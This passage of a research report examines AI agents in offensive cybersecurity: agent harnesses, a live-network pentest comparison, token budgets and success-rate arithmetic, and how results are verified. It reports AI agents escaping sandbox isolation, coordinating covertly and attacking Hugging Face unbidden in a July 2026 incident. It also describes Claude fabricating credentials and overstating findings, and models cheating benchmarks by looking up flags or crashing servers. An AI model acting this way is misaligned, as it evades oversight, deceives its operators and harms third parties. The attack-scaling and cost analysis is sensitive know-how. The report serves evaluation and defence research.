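A harness can also have a model summarise old context and continue from the summary, as PentestGPT and CAI do. AISI has tried a summarising tool too. Singer and colleagues point out that a summary can obscure a clue that only proves important later, on a different machine.

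The fourth remedy is to give sub-agents narrow tasks. Each sub-agent starts with a short context and returns a short result, so the coordinator doesn't have to read the sub-agent's intermediate work. But a sub-agent that knows only its own task may overlook something that matters to the wider attack.

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes ARTEMIS, a research harness that combines most of these remedies. A supervisor model keeps a task list and notes and hands work to sub-agents. A separate module writes each sub-agent's instructions for its task. At the end of each session, ARTEMIS summarises its progress, clears the context and resumes from the summary, which lets it run for many hours.

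| Remedy | GTG-2002 | GTG-1002 | Benchmark harness of Wei and colleagues | Incalmo | ARTEMIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in files | Instructions written in advance, plus logs | Files on services, credentials and progress | None | Not reported | Task list and notes |
| State store outside the model | Not reported | Orchestration layer tracked the state of the attack | None | Database that the model queries | Not reported |
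| Summaries of old context | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Yes, between sessions |
| Sub-agents with narrow tasks | Not reported | Yes, in parallel | None | Ordinary code does the tasks | Yes, up to eight at once |

### What Incalmo's tests say about memory

The closest test of a state store's effect is the version of Incalmo whose planner could not query the network-record and attack-path services. That version lost one to five networks out of ten, but the loss cannot be attributed to memory alone.

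The researchers removed both services together, so some of the loss may come from losing the suggested attack paths rather than the record. But they removed the services only from the planner. The programs that carried out the tasks still used both, so the test doesn't show what would happen to a system with no shared record. The paper's example is also hard to interpret because it compares GPT-4o mini without the services (three networks) to the larger GPT-4o with them (eight).

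Memory alone wasn't enough either, since the version with 19 small operations kept both services and still failed in every network. For the ten models tested, all of which predate Claude Sonnet 4.5, dependable execution apparently mattered more than memory. Memory may matter more than execution for newer models that write working exploits themselves, because the agent would then get far enough for its record of the attack to become the weak point.

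### ARTEMIS on a live university network

Lin and colleagues at Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the security company Gray Swan AI tested ARTEMIS on the real computer science networks of a large research university. The networks had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets, five of them reachable only through a VPN. The researchers paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to look for vulnerabilities and asked for at least ten hours of work. They also ran six existing agent set-ups and two versions of ARTEMIS from the same kind of virtual machine. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, and the researchers scored the first ten.

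A participant's score was the sum of TC + W over its findings. W is a severity weight between 1 and 8. TC measures technical complexity and depends on the difficulty of detecting the flaw (DC) and of exploiting it (EC):

- TC = DC + EC if the participant exploited the flaw
- TC = DC − 0.2 × EC if the participant only verified that it existed.

The scoring therefore favours difficult, completed exploits over long lists of simple flaws. These are the main results:

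| Participant | Submitted | Valid | Severity score | Complexity score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 100% | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 82% | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 55% | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 13 | 10.6 | 23.6 |
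| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

CyAgent is the Cybench benchmark's own agent. The other three set-ups found nothing. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, so their results are little evidence of their ability. Incalmo stalled during early reconnaissance, which Lin and colleagues blame on its rigid structure. The stall supports the doubt about how far Incalmo's success on prepared lab networks carries over to real ones.

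The multi-model version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. Its supervisor rotated among models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and its sub-agents used Sonnet 4. Both its models and its harness contributed to its lead over the other agents.

The three GPT-5 set-ups give a cleaner comparison. ARTEMIS scored 53.2 with six valid findings, Codex 38.6 with four, and CyAgent 19.4 with four. Complexity accounts for 11.6 of the 14.6 points between ARTEMIS and Codex, so ARTEMIS's lead came more from finding harder flaws or exploiting them more fully than from the number or severity of its findings.

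However, each set-up ran only once, and the run times differed widely. Codex ended its run in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours. ARTEMIS's sessions and notes kept it working, so some of its advantage may come from persistent context. But the researchers didn't keep restarting Codex to match ARTEMIS's ten hours, and they left testing ARTEMIS without some of its parts to future work. Their results therefore can't separate the effects of memory, sub-agents and extra time.

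With GPT-5, ARTEMIS solved 48.6 percent of Cybench tasks and CyAgent solved 45.9 percent. The difference is about one task, and Lin and colleagues attribute it to chance. They think ARTEMIS improves planning and execution in large environments but adds no security knowledge to the model, so they did not expect it to help much on single-machine puzzles. An evaluator who tested ARTEMIS only on Cybench would have seen little benefit from it.

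The study also reports that the GPT-5 version cost about $18 an hour and the version with several models $59, while a professional costs about $60. The agents' costs cover only model use. A researcher watched the agents at all times, and a member of the university's IT department monitored the network. The IT team knew about the test and approved actions it would otherwise have blocked, so the study doesn't show whether ARTEMIS could work without being caught.

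### Depth and breadth

An agent gains depth when it completes a longer chain of steps against one target, and breadth when it pursues more targets or leads at once. ARTEMIS's sub-agents mainly provided breadth. When a scan found something interesting, the supervisor could launch a sub-agent to investigate while it continued with other work. On average, 2.82 sub-agents were active at a time. By contrast, one of the best professionals noted a vulnerable server but never went back to it, although other participants reported it.

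ARTEMIS was weaker at following up what it found. It tended to submit a flaw and move on, while the best professionals were more likely to use the flaw to get further into the network. Eighty percent of the professionals found a flaw in a remote-access tool that gave control of Windows machines. ARTEMIS missed it, partly because it had difficulty with graphical interfaces, and reported minor misconfigurations in the same tool instead. When the researchers later pointed ARTEMIS at four flaws it had missed, with varying amounts of help, it found each at least once. More sub-agents would probably not have helped, because ARTEMIS had already reached the right machine and left too early.

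GTG-1002's parallelism also seems to have mostly added breadth, because the framework ran against several targets at once. In Anthropic's exploit example, the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing one to four hours of Claude's work. If two-minute reviews went with one-hour runs and ten-minute reviews with four-hour runs, one operator could in principle supervise 24 to 30 runs at once. In practice, some reviews would overlap, and the estimate leaves out building the framework, but it shows how a small team could attack roughly 30 organisations.

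Attacking many targets produces some successes even if the agents are no better at attacking any one of them. If each target has a 15 percent chance of being breached, independently of the others, an attacker with 30 targets can expect 4.5 intrusions and has a more than 99 percent chance of at least one (1 − 0.85³⁰), compared with 15 percent for an attacker with one target. The 15 percent figure is made up, but the result resembles GTG-1002's "handful" of successes. An extortionist who will take any victim benefits more from this than a spy who wants data from one particular agency.

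The framework's depth more likely came from its memory and its operators. Anthropic says Claude kept its operational context across sessions over several days, which would help it carry on a long intrusion, and people checked its work before the riskier steps. Anthropic doesn't say whether several sub-agents working on the same victim ever achieved something that one agent working for longer could not have.

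### The unplanned collective of July 2026

The largest documented case of agents working together began as an ordinary evaluation. In July 2026, OpenAI was running models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must turn a given software flaw into a working exploit. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models bypassed the controls that isolated them from the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

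OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but they shared an internal service that supplied software packages and discovered that they could leave messages there. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the most detailed account of what followed, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and that about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Two METR staff and a Redwood Research employee produced it after six days at OpenAI.

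Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these accounted for 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents tried to cheat the automatic scorer instead. They attacked Hugging Face without being told to. METR concludes that they did so mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to the tasks.

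The agents improvised much of what GTG-1002 had built deliberately. The message board served as a memory that outlasted any single agent. The agent that founded the board passed its research notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. The newer agent became a coordinator and, while active, sent roughly 10 percent of all the assignments on the board. Other agents took over coordination during the attack and divided the work into specialised parts. The agents also developed conventions for claiming and stopping work, but METR still saw conflicts and duplicated effort.

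Hundreds of these agents worked on the same target, so collaboration could increase depth as well as breadth. One agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server, another reproduced it and posted the method, and a third later ran its own code there. After the first agent's discovery, hundreds of others switched to the attack. OpenAI says the agents took under 13 hours to go from running code in one place to having administrative access across several clusters of machines. They ran code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

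METR believes the group reached milestones that even a very long-running single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached. Its best evidence is a set of experiments in which agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. A single agent would have ended its run by trying such an experiment, so it could not have used the result.

It is much less clear that the attack on Hugging Face needed 700 agents. There was no comparison run in which the same models worked separately. OpenAI attributes the main chain of compromise to "an instance" of its research model, whereas METR attributes successive steps to different agents. If OpenAI's wording is literal, one persistent agent accounted for much of the attack's depth. METR also says it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. During the period METR studied,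 the agents never found a general way to cheat the scorer, and they spent much of their effort evading a check that OpenAI had not implemented. METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts and warns that these readers may have exaggerated how impressive the coordination was.

Both the model and the message board mattered. METR estimates that about 95 percent of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration between agents. Agents had already begun leaving notes for one another during training in May. OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board. An attacker who connected hundreds of copies of a less persistent model might achieve far less.

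The harness also affected how often models compromised systems outside the scope of their task. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that with the production version of Codex and its standing instructions, this rate could fall to less than 1 percent of what it was with the lightweight instructions used in research tests of the models' maximum ability.

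## Token budgets, repeated attempts and tuning

An attacker or evaluator can get more out of a model, without giving it new tools or more sub-agents, by letting it run longer, restarting it after a failure, or using its failures to improve the harness. Recent models gain a lot from longer runs, but many older test limits were too low to show this. Restarts also help, but only against a target that allows them, and a live company network usually doesn't.

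### How much longer runs add

Evaluators used to set modest limits on cyber tests because a larger budget mostly added cost and rarely changed the result. Models lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes and planned badly over long runs. In March 2026, AISI and Irregular reported that this no longer held for the newest models. Each had tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of its private cyber tasks, with limits far above the usual ones. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns.

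The harness sends the model its whole context again on every turn, so a 50-million-token budget lasts 500 turns for an agent whose context holds 100,000 tokens. Both teams compressed old context so that a model could continue after filling its window.

Older and newer models both did better with larger token budgets, but the newer ones gained more. Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than typical test settings allow. About 8 percent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded them as beyond the models' ability. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's suite as 71 CTF tasks, so 8 percent is probably about six tasks.

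AISI warns that it ran too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely, and that it can't say exactly how much of the gain came from the scaffold rather than the model. But it used the same type of scaffold for all its models, which suggests that the ability to use a long run depends largely on the model. The result may also be specific to certain kinds of work, since METR quadrupled Claude Code's limit on its own tasks and saw almost no change.

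In a mid-2026 follow-up, AISI offered an explanation for the late successes. For each of 78 of its own tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, it took the successful run that used the fewest tokens and compared that number with the time a skilled person would need. Token use grew roughly in proportion to human time, or slightly more slowly. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long one. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and an agent that fails them may only have run out of tokens.

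The token budget has a large effect on time horizons. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) measures the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time, which is a stricter horizon than METR's usual one. AISI limits these tests to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over several years. When it recalculated the horizons at 50 million tokens, one recent model's rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and the estimate for the best current models rose from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is partly extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite takes a person 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more.

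Models also appear to improve faster when tested with larger token budgets. For models released over the previous year, AISI's trend was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A government that tracked only low-budget scores would underestimate both the current models and how quickly new ones overtake them.

### What a success costs

AISI found that success rates grow roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used per attempt. If T is the token budget and S the success rate, then

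S ≈ a + b × log₂(T),

where a and b are constants for a given model and set of tasks. Each doubling of the budget adds the same number of percentage points, b.

AISI's illustration is a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times between those points, adding an average of about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. At that rate, the model would reach about 35 percent with 100 million tokens and 50 percent with about 650 million, which is 13 times the 50-million budget. The curve has to flatten eventually because a success rate can't exceed 100 percent.

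Single runs are still cheap. At AISI's 50-million-token limit, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's runs averaged under $1 on easier challenges and up to $20 on medium and most hard ones, while runs on a few hard challenges approached $100. Testing a model properly costs much more, because it requires several attempts at each of many tasks. Five attempts at 71 tasks would cost around $3,550 per model at AISI's average price.

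Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes measuring the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successful runs. If a run costs $10 and one in 20 succeeds, a success costs $200 on average. That is a low price for a working attack, even though the model succeeds only 5 percent of the time. Irregular argues that when a model can carry out an attack on its own, even rarely, the cost of trying again is sometimes the only barrier left.

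As the token budget grows, the cost per success falls and then rises. With a very small budget, almost every run fails, so each success is expensive. The cost falls as runs become long enough to finish the task, then rises because the extra tokens go to runs that have already made a fatal mistake or followed a dead end. AISI saw this dip in its own data and in Irregular's, and suggests that evaluators use it to choose a budget.

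The budget that uses the fewest tokens per success can be too small for some tasks. In AISI's illustration, runs of 2 million tokens succeed 5 percent of the time on average across tasks, so they use at most 40 million tokens per success (2 million divided by 0.05), while runs of 50 million use up to 167 million. But some tasks need more than 10 million tokens, so the short runs would never solve them, however many times they were repeated. A criminal who will take any victim can use the most token-efficient budget, but a spy who wants data from one particular agency has a reason to pay for much longer runs, and a safety test has to allow for both attackers.

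Dollar budgets show how much models differ. *Beyond Success Rate* tested several 2026 models on 39 Cybench challenges, with three runs of each, and gave them a command line and a Python interpreter. It then checked how many successes would have fit within a limit of $0.80 per run.

- DeepSeek v4 Flash, an inexpensive open-weight model, solved 76.1 percent within $0.80 and 86.4 percent within $2.10.
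- Claude Opus 4.8 gained 18.8 points from spending beyond $0.80.
- GPT-5.5 gained only 2.6 points, because it solved most challenges for less than $0.80. Its overall rate of 94.1 percent was the highest, at $1.16 per solved challenge.

Most of the models found nearly all their solutions within about 50 tool calls, but DeepSeek v4 Flash was still finding new ones after 800. On these puzzles, a weaker model could therefore make up some of the difference by working longer. That is useful to an attacker, who can run an open-weight model without a provider watching.

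Extra budget did not help when a model refused the work. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused about 91 percent. Extra budget also did little on a defensive task in which models investigated an intrusion through security logs. Doubling the limit raised DeepSeek v4 Flash's score from 73.0 to 73.9 percent, well within the noise. AISI suspects that more compute helps most when an agent can check its work and recover from mistakes, as it can when it writes an exploit and runs it.

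### Long runs on cyber ranges

Cyber ranges need the largest token budgets. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones, its 32-step corporate network attack, with a budget below 30 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million, which would be generous for a CTF, none would have completed it.

In May 2026, AISI published results with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview finished the range in six of ten attempts, while the first version and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each finished it in three of ten. Claude Opus 4.6, which AISI had ranked second to the first Mythos Preview, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

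With only ten attempts, a change from three successes to six could easily be chance. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is also some evidence of improvement. AISI points out that the two versions have the same product name, so a test of one may understate the other's ability.

These results are lower bounds on performance in the ranges, because scores kept rising up to the 100-million-token limit and AISI expects them to rise beyond it. The ranges have no defenders and give the agent access to the network from the start, so the results are a less certain guide to real intrusions.

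A tester with 100 million tokens can use them on one long attempt or several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared these choices on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, using the same total budget for each. Several short attempts helped most on medical and academic questions that the model answered without tools. They helped least on software and mathematics tasks, in which the agent builds up files and results as it works.

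This comparison excludes the cyber data. A network attack probably behaves more like the software tasks, because an agent that restarts loses the machines and passwords it has captured. This is one reason to expect long runs, or notes that survive a restart, to help more on a cyber range than on a set of puzzles.

### Five ways to improve an agent

Wei and colleagues tested five ways an adversary could improve an agent without a stronger model to learn from or a human expert. Two of them happen before the attack.

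| Change | What the adversary does | When |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | Restarts the agent with an empty memory until one attempt works | During the attack |
| More rounds | Lets each attempt continue for longer | During the attack |
| Prompt refinement | Has the model read its failed attempt and add advice to the task description for the next one | During the attack |
| Self-training | Fine-tunes the model on its own successful attempts at practice tasks | Before the attack |
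| Workflow refinement | Has the model propose new ways of organising the agent's steps, and keeps the one that scores best on practice tasks | Before the attack |

With one attempt of 20 rounds, the researchers' agent, running on an open-weight model, solved 58 percent of the 36 InterCode test puzzles. The researchers then allowed eight hours on an H100, a common data-centre processor, which cost less than $36. The best method within that budget raised the share of puzzles solved by more than 40 percent relative to the baseline, from 58 percent to above 81 percent.

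Prompt refinement gave the largest gain. It needs only one extra model call after each failure, and it beat plain repetition because each new attempt could avoid the previous mistake. A pass@k score based on independent attempts therefore underestimates an adversary who learns between attempts.

More attempts and more rounds also helped on all three benchmarks tested, though the benefit shrank as the numbers grew. In long runs the agent often got stuck repeating a single command, and its context filled up because the harness had no way to shorten it. AISI's agents could compress their context and used much newer models, so they may have avoided some of these problems.

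Fine-tuning the model on only 33 of its own successful attempts at the practice tasks improved its results on the test tasks after five passes through the data. Ten passes made the model better at solving a practice task on the first try, but its answers became more alike, so it gained less from further attempts. An adversary who expects only one chance might still choose ten passes, but one who can retry would be worse off.

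Workflow refinement also produced better agents, although scores varied a lot between candidates. The researchers report the best workflow found, so part of its lead may be due to luck.

Part of the 40 percent gain comes from counting more tries, because the experiment compares a baseline of one attempt with methods that may use many. The test has only 36 tasks, so each is worth almost three percentage points, and the tasks come from a contest for high-school students. The model dates from 2024 and is far weaker than those attackers probably used in 2025. A current model might solve nearly all the tasks on the first attempt, leaving little to improve. The experiment shows that cheap tuning can matter, but the gain shouldn't be added to any newer model's score.

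The researchers recommend that evaluators raise the number of attempts and rounds until the score stops rising, and show that it has stopped. This is affordable for school-level puzzles. On The Last Ones, evaluators would have to pay for runs of more than 100 million tokens without knowing when the score would level off.

### Targets that remember failed attempts

Most of these improvements depend on whether the attacker can reset the target. Wei and colleagues call a target non-stateful if the attacker can reset it, and stateful if it keeps the effects of earlier actions, as a login page does when it locks an account.

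A stateful target allows only one attempt, which rules out repetition and prompt refinement. More rounds still help, although the agent can't undo a bad step. Self-training and workflow refinement can also be used because they happen beforehand, but they need practice tasks and, in these experiments, much more computing power. With a small budget, most of the extra risk was therefore in cases where the target could be reset.

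An attacker can sometimes get repeated attempts at a target by practising on a copy, as GTG-10007 did with security appliances in its own lab. The copy needs to include only the product with the flaw, not the whole organisation. The attacker then needs only one good attempt with the tested exploit on the live system.

A single intrusion often includes both kinds of work, so one success rate can't describe it. Suppose an evaluator runs an agent 12 times on a task and it succeeds twice. The pass@k formula, 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), with n = 12 and c = 2, gives:

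| Attempts allowed (k) | Calculation | pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − 10/12 | 17% |
| 3 | 1 − 120/220 | 45% |
| 6 | 1 − 210/924 | 77% |
| 11 | 1 − 0/12 | 100% |

For an attacker who can make six attempts to find a flaw in a downloaded program, the relevant success rate is 77 percent. If the same task is on a live server that locks out intruders after one mistake, the relevant rate is 17 percent. Both rates come from the same 12 runs of the same model and harness.

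The last row shows 100 percent only because any 11 of the 12 runs must include at least one of the two successes. A fresh set of 11 runs might include none. To avoid this artefact, evaluators need many more runs than the k they report.

Two successes in 12 are also weak evidence about the agent's real success rate, because a standard 95 percent interval runs from about 2 to 48 percent. Across that range, the chance of at least one success in six independent attempts is between 12 and 98 percent. A system card that reports only a pass@k score leaves out this uncertainty, which matters most for the rare successes that safety testers are looking for.

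### Many targets instead of many attempts

An attacker who can't retry against one organisation can move on to another, so a list of targets can serve much the same purpose as retries in a lab. Even at a 10 percent chance per target, an attacker with 30 independent targets can expect three successes and has a 96 percent chance of at least one (1 − 0.9³⁰). An evaluator who measured the same agent on one target would report a 10 percent success rate and might reasonably call it unreliable. Having many targets favours attackers because they can ignore their failures, while each organisation they breach bears its own loss.

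Real targets aren't independent, and this can change the result a lot. The attacker's method might have a 50 percent chance of failing everywhere, perhaps because the model can't exploit the one flaw it depends on, and otherwise work on each target with probability 20 percent. The average chance per target and the expected number of successes would stay at 10 percent and three, but the chance of at least one success would fall from 96 percent to about 50 percent.

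Several things could link the outcomes in this way. The targets may run the same software and install the same update. Defenders may warn one another about an attack. All the agents may run on the same model and fail at the same step. A provider that detects the campaign can ban the attackers' accounts and interrupt every intrusion.

When some organisations are better defended than others and the outcomes are otherwise independent, the chance of at least one success is at least as high as if every target had the same average chance of being breached. One very weak organisation on the list can make a success almost certain. Attackers can also learn from early failures, which raises their chances against later targets and isn't captured by a formula that assumes fixed chances.

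### What the attackers spent

No published source gives the token budget of a real attacker, so nobody outside Anthropic can place GTG-1002 on AISI's curve. Wei and colleagues assumed a budget of eight GPU hours to show how much even a very small budget can add.

AISI's prices suggest that money was probably not the main limit. Ten runs against each of 30 targets, at $10 a run, would cost $3,000. Real intrusions may use far more tokens than AISI's CTF tasks, but even at a hundred times the cost, the total would be $300,000, which a state-sponsored group could pay. GTG-2002 asked individual victims for at least $75,000. Attackers who use stolen API keys, as GTG-50029 did, don't pay for the tokens.

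Attackers are more plausibly limited by the risk that the provider or the victim notices a long run. Providers record the tokens each account uses, so Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing the totals for the accounts it banned.

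## How results are checked, and by whom

A test harness scores a CTF task by comparing the flag, a string the agent submits, with a stored answer. An intruder in a real network has no stored answer to compare against. A stolen password may no longer work, and a supposedly secret database may hold records that anyone can download. GTG-1002 dealt with this by using automatic checks on some steps and short human reviews on others. Test harnesses check the flag exactly, but their weakness is that they usually don't check how the agent got it.

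### What a flag does for an agent

*AgentLSD* (2026) studies agents that encounter misleading material in CTF tasks. It contrasts these tasks, where a correct flag is an objective test of success, with open-ended security work, where success may depend on judgement, reporting style or partial findings.

A flag also affects how the agent behaves during the test. In Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, AI models solved nine of ten challenges. Irregular thinks the flags suited the models, because a clear end point pushes an agent to keep going after a few partial discoveries. It expects noisier results in real penetration testing, where progress is gradual. ARTEMIS's behavior is consistent with this view, since it often moved on too early on a university network that had no flags.

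### How GTG-1002 checked its agents' work

The framework's strongest automatic check was the callback, because the signal came from the target rather than from Claude. Stolen credentials can be tested in a similar way, since a login either works or fails, and Claude tried them against internal systems itself. There is no comparable test for whether stolen data is valuable.

People made the decisions that these checks couldn't settle. Anthropic estimates that they stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points per campaign, and it gives timings for two examples:

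| Example | Claude's work | Operator's work | When the operator stepped in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a flaw | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes | After Claude had tested the exploit and written a report, but before it used the exploit to get in |
| Extracting a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes | After Claude had copied, sorted and summarised the data |

If the short reviews were paired with the short runs, the operator supplied about 3 to 5 percent of the combined time, less than the 10 to 20 percent of effort that Anthropic attributes to people across the campaign. The examples start after someone has chosen a target and built the framework, which may explain the difference.

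The operator in the first example couldn't have redone four hours of technical work in ten minutes, so they probably relied on the callback as evidence that the exploit worked and mainly decided whether to go ahead. Human approval also didn't cover every risky step. In the database example, Claude created an account for lasting access to the system well before the operator's review.

### Claude's false claims

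Anthropic reports that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally fabricated data. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as critical discoveries.

A login attempt exposes a false credential in seconds, but a failed login on a live network may alert the defenders. Spotting public information takes more work, because someone has to know or find out that it is public. Neither check reveals flaws the agent missed, since the operator sees only what the agent reports.

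According to Anthropic, the false claims made the operation less effective, and the operators had to validate all claimed results carefully. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but doesn't say how many hours the operators lost or whether any intrusion failed because of a false claim. Reviews of two to ten minutes also seem too short for careful validation of every result. The operators may have done more checking outside Claude, where Anthropic couldn't see it, or the timed examples may show runs that went well.

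False claims are a bigger problem against hard targets. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent reports all its real successes and also claims success in a quarter of its failures. If it succeeds in 80 of 100 attempts, it makes 85 claims, and five are false. If it succeeds in only 20, it makes 40 claims, and half are false. An agent that seems trustworthy on easy machines could therefore mislead its operator badly on difficult ones.

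Researchers have tried to automate this kind of checking. Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026), in *Big Enough to Break Out*, tested a newer, autonomous version of PentestGPT in which ordinary code accepts an observation into the agent's record only if it is an exact excerpt from real tool output. This should stop an agent from inventing a credential, but probably not from overrating a real document, because the excerpt would be genuine.

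ARTEMIS uses a triage module that judges whether a finding is relevant, tries to reproduce it, and classifies and reports it. Lin and colleagues say this greatly reduces noise and the risk of false positives. Even so, nearly half of the findings that ARTEMIS submitted with GPT-5 were invalid, so a person still had to sort the valid reports from the rest.

### What the operators added

An evaluation without people measures what a model and harness can do alone, but GTG-1002's results came from a model and harness working with operators who could stop a bad lead or choose a better one. How much the operators added depends on their role, and "human in the loop" can describe very different ones.

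Lovelace and colleagues also tested an older version of PentestGPT with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. This test was at one extreme of human involvement, because a person ran each command and returned the output but didn't choose actions, correct the model or change the plan. The system never solved two of its three target machines, though it completed about half the subtasks on them. In the stalled runs that the researchers could review, the agents already had evidence of a way forward but never formed a concrete idea for an exploit from it.

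A skilled operator reading the same record might have supplied that idea in a minute. Lovelace and colleagues didn't test this, but hints did help ARTEMIS find flaws it had missed. A little human help may therefore matter a lot when an agent lacks only one idea.

Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 mostly describes operators approving and reviewing, and barely mentions hints or corrections. Approval alone doesn't make an agent better at writing exploits, but it can save hours of work on a false lead and ensure that the next phase starts from facts. If the operators also helped agents that got stuck, the number of intrusions overstates Claude's own ability.

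Human uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people, come closer to measuring this combined performance than autonomous tests do. An evaluator could also run the same cyber range twice, once without people and once with a skilled tester who can review the agent's work a few times for ten minutes each. The difference in results would be an estimate of what GTG-1002's style of supervision adds.

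### Flags without an attack

Errors in benchmark checking are mostly in the opposite direction. In August 2026, *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues) examined runs by six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 240 challenges from four CTF benchmarks. All ran in D-CIPHER, a harness in which a planner directs other agents, with a limit of $3 per attempt.

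For each run, the researchers located the first step that really exploited the target and the point where the flag first appeared. If the exploit came first, they counted the flag as the result of an attack. Otherwise they looked for another explanation. These are the results for the 1,056 flags that the agents recovered:

| Where the flag came from | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An attack the agent carried out | 770 | 72.9% |
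| Reasoning that human reviewers verified | 115 | 10.9% |
| Direct exposure, with no attack needed | 151 | 14.3% |
| Memory or an outside source | 17 | 1.6% |
| A guess, a leak or an unclear source | 3 | 0.3% |

Counting only solutions with evidence of an executed attack lowers every model's score by 17.4 to 22.6 percent (the study's totals suggest these are percentage points). This rule is too strict as a measure of skill, because many puzzles can legitimately be solved by working out the flag through reasoning. If solutions reached by verified reasoning also counted, the overall score would fall by about 12 points.

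Cybench had the largest share of unsupported flags, 31.0 percent, compared with 8.6 percent for CTFTiny, a smaller benchmark. The stricter scoring also changed the models' ranking, so these errors don't cancel out when comparing them.

In two of the cases the researchers describe, the agent couldn't reach its target. DeepSeek V4 Pro repeatedly failed to download the program it was supposed to run, wrote that the challenge was well known and produced the flag anyway. Claude Opus 4.8 found the organisers' solution in a public code repository. An ordinary flag check would count both as solved, although a broken test environment had made the intended attack impossible.

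The method is limited because language models did most of the judging and the researchers had no reference solutions. Security researchers who rechecked 92 runs agreed with 93.5 percent of the verdicts that an attack had taken place and 86.7 percent of the verdicts that one hadn't. On very simple challenges, even a human reviewer can't always tell an exploit from a shortcut. An unsupported flag also doesn't prove that the model couldn't carry out the attack.

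### Looking up the answer

Agents rarely looked up answers in the study by Milner and colleagues, but they do so much more often when they have search tools. CAISI first documented the problem in its own cyber tests in late 2025. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI, found that in at least 0.3 percent of its Cybench runs, the agent succeeded because it had found a flag or a solution online. GPT-5 did this three times and o3 once.

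A higher share, 4.8 percent, cheated successfully on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench. The benchmark's automatic checker looks for a particular effect on a server, which the agent is supposed to cause by exploiting a specified flaw. According to CAISI, several models caused the effect in another way, for example by overloading the server until it stopped responding. The agents also tried often to guess Cybench flags but never succeeded.

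In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) found far more cheating. They gave 22 models web search and no instruction against cheating, then ran each model once on each of 23 Cybench tasks. The models passed 210 of the 506 runs and cheated in 78 of those. That is 15.4 percent of all runs, about 50 times CAISI's rate. GPT-5.4 passed ten tasks, only two of them without cheating.

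Part of the difference comes from the method. The web tools made solutions easy to find, and the researchers counted any pass with signs of cheating as cheating, even if the agent might have solved the task without it. With a standard warning against cheating, the average share of tasks solved without cheating rose from 26.1 to 36.0 percent, which suggests that some models had looked up answers they could have worked out. Each model had only one run per task, so small differences between models mean little.

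Kouremetis and colleagues also read the system cards or technical reports of the developers they tested. Four developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI) evaluated cyber ability, but none reported auditing those results for cheating. Their scores aren't necessarily inflated, since a test without internet access leaves much less room to cheat, but readers of the documents can't tell how many passes involved cheating.

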